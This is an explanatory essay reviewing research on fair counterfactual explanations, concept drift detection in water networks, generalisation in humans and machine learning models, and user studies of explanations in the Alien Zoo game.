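A model's explanations can disadvantage a group too. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have to change for the model to decide differently. Artelt and Hammer use the standard definition, in which the explanation for a person x is the alternative x′ that minimises:

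ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C × θ(x′, x)

The first term penalises an alternative for which the model h does not give the desired decision y′. The second penalises the alternative's distance θ from the person's present situation. This distance is the cost of the explanation, which Artelt and Hammer measure by adding up the sizes of all the changes. If someone has to raise their income by 0.5 on a standardised scale and lower their debts by 0.3, the cost is 0.8. Artelt and Hammer acknowledge that this sum is a rough proxy for difficulty and that a realistic measure needs knowledge of the field.

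Under this definition, explanations are fair between groups if the sizes of the changes they require have a similar distribution in each group. The test used in practice requires only similar averages. A model fails this test if women need a large increase in income to change its decision and men need a small one, even if it never uses sex as an input.

Their method first calculates the cost of an ordinary explanation for everyone in a set of known cases and finds the group with the higher average. For each new person, it then draws a cost z at random from that disadvantaged group and adds a penalty to the search for an explanation:

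C₁ × max(0, z − θ(x, x′))

The formula penalizes explanations that cost less than z. The sentence below it in the paper instead describes a penalty on explanations that cost more than z. That sentence is probably a mistake, because the formula fits both the results and the stated aim of matching the disadvantaged group's costs.

Artelt and Hammer tested the method with three kinds of classifier on three data sets. The clearest improvement was on Crime, which contains socio-economic records of American communities, with race as the protected attribute. With logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, the gap between the two groups' median costs shrank from 0.55 to 0.15, but both medians rose, from 1.75 to 2.06 and from 1.20 to 1.91.

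When the method looked for the closest counterfactual, the median change required rose for both groups in all nine tests, while the gap between the groups shrank in five. On credit card data with logistic regression, the median rose from 0.96 to 1.62 for one group and from 0.97 to 1.65 for the other. Both increased by about 70 per cent, and the gap the method was meant to reduce grew from 0.01 to 0.03. Some of the increase may be due to the software, since the researchers used a specialised tool for the ordinary explanations and a general-purpose search for the fair ones.

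Results were more mixed when the method had to choose a real case from the training data. Costs rose for both groups in five tests, rose for one and fell for the other in three, and fell for both in one.

### The levelling-down objection

The changes that the explanations recommend get larger because an ordinary closest counterfactual is already the smallest change that produces the desired prediction, at least if the search succeeds. A method that leaves the model alone can therefore equalise the size of these changes between groups only by making some of them larger.

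The method also raises costs for the disadvantaged group, as a small example shows. Suppose that group's two members have costs of 1 and 3, while both members of the other group have costs of 1. The method draws 1 or 3 with equal probability and raises any explanation with a lower cost to that level. The advantaged group's average rises from 1 to 2. The disadvantaged member with a cost of 1 is also raised to 3 half the time, so that group's average rises from 2 to 2.5. This halves the gap between the groups without lowering anyone's cost.

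Philosophers call this levelling down. The objection to it, which Derek Parfit named, is that making people more equal is no improvement if it harms some and helps nobody. One reply is that equality is one value among several, so such a change can be better in one respect and worse overall. This reply defends equality as an ideal, but the method would still need some other benefit to justify the harm.

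A better reply is that the groups may compete. If a law school has a fixed number of places, giving men advice that is easy to follow can leave fewer places for women, so making the men's advice harder may help women. This fits Artelt and Hammer's concern with one group's disadvantage relative to another. However, their tests do not model competition, and the disadvantaged group's advice also became harder.

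Another problem is that the method leaves the model unchanged. If an extra 500 dollars a month would still be enough for a loan, an applicant who is told "700" has only lost useful information, and anyone who finds out the real figure can ignore the advice. Gupta and colleagues, whose earlier work Artelt and Hammer build on, instead change how the model is trained, which could reduce how much the disadvantaged group actually has to change. Artelt and Hammer present avoiding retraining as their method's main advantage. This is convenient for a company that cannot alter its model, but it is also why the method levels down.

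### Later work on recourse and perceived fairness

Research since then has questioned whether equal cost is the right target. Most of it uses the term "recourse" for a person's ability to get a better decision by changing something. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes several rival standards. One counts only the extra cost of keeping advice realistic and limiting the number of changes. Another, from Barrainkua and colleagues, combines recourse with the decisions themselves as a "social burden". If a bank rejects 10 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another, and every rejected person faces a cost of 2, the explanations are equally demanding, but the burden averaged over all applicants is 0.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

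By this standard, Artelt and Hammer's tests leave out an important group, the people whom the model wrongly turned down. They calculated explanations only for cases that the model classified correctly.

Fair decisions do not guarantee fair recourse, which is a person's ability to get a better decision by changing their circumstances. A model is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), such a model can still make recourse harder for some groups than others, because the causal links between people's circumstances differ between groups. For example, one person may get a pay rise just by asking, while another may first need a new qualification.

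The random draw in Artelt and Hammer's method conflicts with individual fairness, since two identical applicants can get different advice. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) try to satisfy both individual and group fairness. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and reward it for giving similar people similar advice and for giving each group an equal chance of success and an equal choice of options. They report that the method achieved both kinds of fairness on three benchmark data sets while keeping the advice realistic and close to people's present situation. Offering several routes is also useful because the one that seems to require the least change may be impossible for a particular person.

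All of these standards are formal, meaning that a computer can check them without asking anyone. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, argue that such checks are not enough, because people judge a system by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong or incomplete. People also care whether the procedure is consistent and open to challenge, and whether they are treated with respect and given a proper explanation. Equal rates between groups cover at best one part of perceived fairness, the fair distribution of outcomes. Lindermayr and colleagues therefore want a system to pass both a formal audit and the judgement of those affected. Their framework is at an early, theoretical stage, and they have no data yet, but they plan to interview people such as caseworkers and applicants.

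None of the three papers from Hammer's group includes the views of the people affected on its idea of fairness. Water customers might accept slightly more false alarms in return for equal detection. Loan applicants seem less likely to accept advice that a program has made harder to follow to match the advice given to others.

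## Robustness to change and the needs of the people who use AI

The error rates and fairness scores in the previous section come from test data that resemble the training data, but the data a system receives in use may stop resembling them. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data received in use in how often each kind of case occurs, which is called the distribution. When the difference develops over time, researchers call it concept drift.

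A model can get worse without changing, as the care bed would on a ward where everyone has Alzheimer's. Similarly, a bank's model that is less accurate for self-employed applicants will make more mistakes as their share grows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, call this virtual drift, because the mix of cases changes but the right answer for each case does not. In real drift, the right answer changes too. If interest rates rise, people whose income used to be sufficient may start to default, so even a model that was perfect at launch will make mistakes. The bank can notice virtual drift in the applications as they arrive, but it may not detect real drift until it knows who repaid, which can take years.

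### What changes in a water network

Changes in a water network have many causes. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of machine learning for water networks that Hammer co-wrote, describes how pressure follows customers' daily and weekly habits and also varies with seasons, weather and holidays. Over decades, cities grow and the climate changes in ways nobody can predict well. Sensors age and fail, and pipes leak. An operator should ignore a normal weekend change in demand, replace a faulty sensor and repair a leaking pipe, but all three show up as changes in the same few pressure readings, since most junctions have no sensor. SAIL's two test areas have similar problems. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that industrial equipment wears out and patients' health changes.

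A utility could train a classifier on examples of "leak" and "no leak", but it would have few examples of leaks because they are rare. Vaquet and colleagues found such attempts only on very small networks. Many systems instead predict the normal pressure and raise an alarm when the measured pressure is too far from it, as the leak detector in the previous section does. This works only if the model's predictions get worse during a leak.

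Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, simulated a network modelled on part of the old town of Limassol in Cyprus, with 661 junctions, 764 pipes and 29 pressure sensors. Each simulation covered 364 days and contained one leak, between 7 and 19 millimetres across. Models that predicted each sensor's reading from the others detected leaks of 15 to 19 millimetres reasonably well, but did barely better than chance on small ones. Robustness is usually an advantage, but it is a drawback in this method, which detects leaks from prediction errors. The models generalised so well that their predictions stayed accurate when there was a small leak.

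### How a drift detector works and what it misses

The alternative is to leave out the prediction and compare the data from two periods directly. The method that did best in the leak study, D3, comes from other researchers, but Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer chose the periods to suit water networks. It works like this:

1. Take the readings from the past week and from the week before. With a reading every 15 minutes, each week, or "window", contains 672 sets of 29 pressure values.
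2. Train a simple classifier to tell which of the two weeks a set of values comes from.
3. Test it on sets that it did not see in training. If nothing has changed, it can only guess. If it does clearly better than guessing, raise the alarm.
4. Move both windows forward and repeat.

Hinder and colleagues present a theorem in their drift survey that a data stream has drift exactly when the data and the time of observation are statistically dependent. In other words, the stream has drift if a reading contains any clue to when it was taken.

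The length of the windows is crucial. With one-day windows, the detector compares Friday with Saturday and reports the weekend as a change. A one-week window always contains five working days and two weekend days, so the weekly rhythm cancels out. With windows of two weeks or more, the change of season has a larger effect than the leak.

A linear version of D3 with one-week windows detected even the 7-millimetre leaks, though only after about five days, and detected large leaks sooner. It clearly improves on the prediction method and needs neither a plan of the pipes nor records from a time without leaks.

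The trick that hides weekends can also hide faults. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out exactly which changes a detector of this type cannot see. Let f(t) be the share of readings at time t that have some property, such as low pressure. Two neighbouring windows of length l look the same at every moment if and only if:

f(t) = f(t + l)

The detector therefore cannot detect a pattern that repeats in every window, however large the pattern or good the comparison. If somebody has been illegally tapping a main every Sunday night since before monitoring began, one-week windows will never reveal it. A permanent leak also becomes undetectable after two weeks, because both windows then contain it, so an operator who misses the first alarms will get no more for that leak.

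The researchers ran 500 tests for each setting on artificial data, and the results confirmed the theory with only one clear exception. One remedy is to run two detectors with different windows, which together miss only the changes that each would miss alone. Another is to look for a link between data and time within a single window, which avoids the problem. In the leak study, however, the detector of this type did worse because it could not cancel out the weekly rhythm.

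In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) doubt that drift detection is a well-defined task. They argue that the drift a detector reports results from the choice of windows and not necessarily from a change in the world. The weekend alarms support this argument. In tests on 11 data streams, they also found that conventional models, some of them retrained every 50 cases, often outperformed models designed to react to drift.

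This second finding matters more to a bank than to a water utility. Regular retraining may give the bank the accurate predictions it wants, but the utility wants to find the leak, and a model retrained on data from a leaking network would learn to treat the leak as normal. The detector in *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) therefore raises an alarm before retraining. Gower-Winter and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer. Outside a simulation, people seldom know when a change really happened, so they cannot easily check the detector. A utility can at least send someone to look for the leak, but the Bielefeld results come entirely from simulated leaks.

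### How people and models generalise

A drift detector can show that the data have changed, but whether a model still gives the right answers depends on how well it generalises, that is, how well it handles cases that were not in its training data. Hammer used planets to explain this in *KI lernt anders als Menschen*, a July 2026 interview with Welt der Physik. A model trained on parts of the orbits of Mars and Saturn may predict those two orbits correctly and still get the Earth's wrong. If it also predicts the Earth's orbit correctly, it has generalised.

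A model can fit its data perfectly and still fail this test. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.88 years to orbit it. Saturn is 9.58 times as far away and takes 29.5 years. A straight line through these two points fits both planets perfectly, but it gives the Earth a year of little more than a month. Kepler's third law, by which the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the distance, fits both planets and gives the Earth the right year. Hammer says that her group of researchers was interested in this difference between predicting the data and learning the law behind them.

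The interview is about *Aligning generalization between humans and machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The paper grew out of a seminar that Hammer co-organised in May 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Its 25 authors review existing research in AI and cognitive science and report no new experiment.

They distinguish three meanings of "generalisation". It can be a process, such as working out Kepler's law from observed orbits, the product of that process, such as the law itself, or the application of that product to a new case, such as the Earth. The process has three forms. Abstraction gets a rule from examples, extension applies the rule to further situations, and analogy adapts it to a new setting, as when an astronomer adjusts Kepler's law for the moons of Jupiter. Mathematical guarantees exist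 mainly for abstraction, and only when the new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. There is no general guarantee for data that have shifted.

Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and today's most common models differ in all three respects. People tend to form a few concepts, often about causes, which they can combine and carry over to new situations. Statistical models, which include neural networks and large language models, pick up correlations and represent them as probabilities. The paper compares them with two other families. Knowledge-based methods start from explicit rules or equations, and instance-based methods store past cases and look up the most similar ones. Some of its ratings are:

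| Property | Statistical | Knowledge-based | Instance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient with large amounts of data | yes | no | yes |
| Learns from a few examples | no | yes | yes |
| Copes with noisy or shifted data | no | no | yes |
| Combines known parts in new ways | no | yes | no |
| Gives explainable predictions | no | yes | no |

The paper's argument for combining families is that none has every property. The ratings are deliberately strict and give no partial credit, so a family can be rated "no" despite a lot of progress. They are also judgements about whole families, and recent tests of particular models contradict some of them.

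### Sunglasses and unfamiliar fruit

Hammer uses sunglasses to illustrate shifted data. A person who puts them on can usually still tell what a picture shows, but an AI system would at first interpret the darkened pictures less well, she says, because the data have shifted systematically.

Only a few years before *LAION-C* (2025), people were far better than image models at recognising distorted images. The paper compared a range of models with people on distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data. The models were typically more accurate than people when the researchers changed an image's brightness or covered parts of it. People were still more accurate than most models on images broken into mosaics or disturbed by glitches, but the best models equalled or slightly surpassed people on these too.

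It is less clear that these models cope with change as people do. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found models that handle both images and text fairly robust to many common kinds of image damage, and suggests that this is because their huge training sets already contain such images. If so, what looks like generalisation is partly the result of broad training data, and the robustness would not extend to kinds of damage missing from that data. The same paper found the models more affected by noise, blur and snow, and *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes them as still sensitive to damage that people can often see past.

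The evidence on shape supports Hammer's broader claim better. A September 2026 study in *iScience*, led by Biyu J. He of New York University, tested more than 200 neural networks on distorted images. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the networks consistently did worse than people when only an object's overall shape remained. The networks relied on local patterns, such as texture. n-tv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) gives the example of a cat, which a person recognises from a rough silhouette.

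Training may narrow the gap between human and machine vision. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), a paper in *Nature*, reports that adding knowledge about human judgements to image models made them more robust to data that differed from their training data. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of a model that can identify hundreds of makes of car but may miss that cars and aeroplanes are both large metal vehicles.

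She also claims that people need far fewer examples than widely used AI methods, which need very large amounts of data to learn to recognise a fruit that a person can recognise after seeing it once. This is right about training a model from scratch, but misleading about a model already trained on millions of other images. Such a model can turn one photograph of the fruit into a list of numbers, store the list, and later recognise the fruit when a new photograph produces a similar list. People don't start from scratch either. Ilievski and colleagues themselves attribute people's ability to learn from a few examples to a lifetime of experience, and credit large language models with "remarkable capabilities" for learning from a few examples in a prompt.

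A fair comparison would therefore have to count everything each side has seen before, as well as the examples of the new fruit. People probably still learn from far less, at least for language, since nobody reads more than a tiny fraction of what a large language model trains on. Another problem with tests that use few examples is that the answers may already be in the training data. Ilievski and colleagues cite a finding that ChatGPT did surprisingly well on tests published before its release and much worse on later ones. This finding concerns an early version, so it is more useful as a warning about old tests than as a guide to what models can do in 2026.

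### When a person and a model disagree

Ilievski and colleagues report that, in many fields, teams of people and AI models have so far often done worse than the best person or the best model working alone. If people and models make different mistakes, a team should be able to do better than either alone.

Suppose, for example, that a model diagnoses 90 of 100 tumours correctly and a doctor 80, and that at least one of them is right in 96 cases. Both are right in 74 cases, only the model in 16 and only the doctor in six. A team that always chose the right answer when the two disagreed would score 96. But if the doctor settles those 22 disagreements by tossing a coin, the team will score about 85, which is worse than the model alone. To beat the model, the doctor has to choose correctly in at least 17 of the 22.

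Ilievski and colleagues think it is generally enough for a model's results to match human concepts, even if it reaches them in a different way. When the model and a doctor disagree, though, the doctor needs to know how the model got its answer, in terms of concepts that doctors use. Explanations are meant to provide this, and testing whether they do requires experiments with users.

### What people learn from explanations

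Hammer's group has run such experiments on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a model to decide differently. Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Hammer designed an online game called the Alien Zoo, in which players look after a group of imaginary animals and choose which plants to feed them. A model uses their choice to calculate whether the group grows or shrinks. Players know nothing about feeding these animals beforehand, so any improvement must come from what they learn during the game.

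In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2023), the three researchers compared two groups of players. One group also learned which feed would have given a better result, and the other received no explanation. Players with explanations did better and found the feedback more useful. *For Better or Worse* (2023) tested which kind of counterfactual helps, with 161 participants. Each player saw choices that would have led to a better result, choices that would have led to a worse one, a mixture, or none. Players who saw better alternatives did best and understood the system better than those who saw worse ones. The mixture also helped, compared with worse alternatives or none.

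*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, compares the closest counterfactual, which changes as little as possible, with a "plausible" one, which must also resemble real data. Players learned more from the closest counterfactuals, although many researchers prefer plausible ones because they seem more realistic. The two groups rated their experience about the same, so designers who only asked users whether they liked an explanation would have missed the difference.

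This is another reason to doubt the previous section's method for equalising explanations between groups. Because that method moves away from the closest counterfactual by design, its advice may be harder to learn from as well as harder to follow.

An important limit of the game is that the model determines what happens to the animals, so it is never wrong. The experiments show that counterfactuals can help beginners learn what a model rewards, but a doctor who disagrees with a model's diagnosis needs to find out whether the model is mistaken. Someone who has learned a faulty model's rule well may be more inclined to follow it.

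Closest counterfactuals also have a weakness that someone who sees only one of them would not notice. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021), which Hammer co-wrote, shows that a small change in a person's data can produce a very different explanation. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who earns at least 3,000 euros a month or owes no more than 1,000. An applicant who earns 2,600 and owes 1,410 is 400 euros short on income and 410 over on debt, so the closest counterfactual is to earn more. A neighbour who has the same income but owes 20 euros less is only 390 over on debt, so the closest counterfactual is to pay off debt instead.

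Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues propose plausible counterfactuals as a more stable alternative, but players of the Alien Zoo learned less from them. The right choice probably depends on the user. A loan officer who sees hundreds of explanations a month needs to learn how the model behaves, while two neighbours who compare their letters from the bank will want to know why their advice differs.
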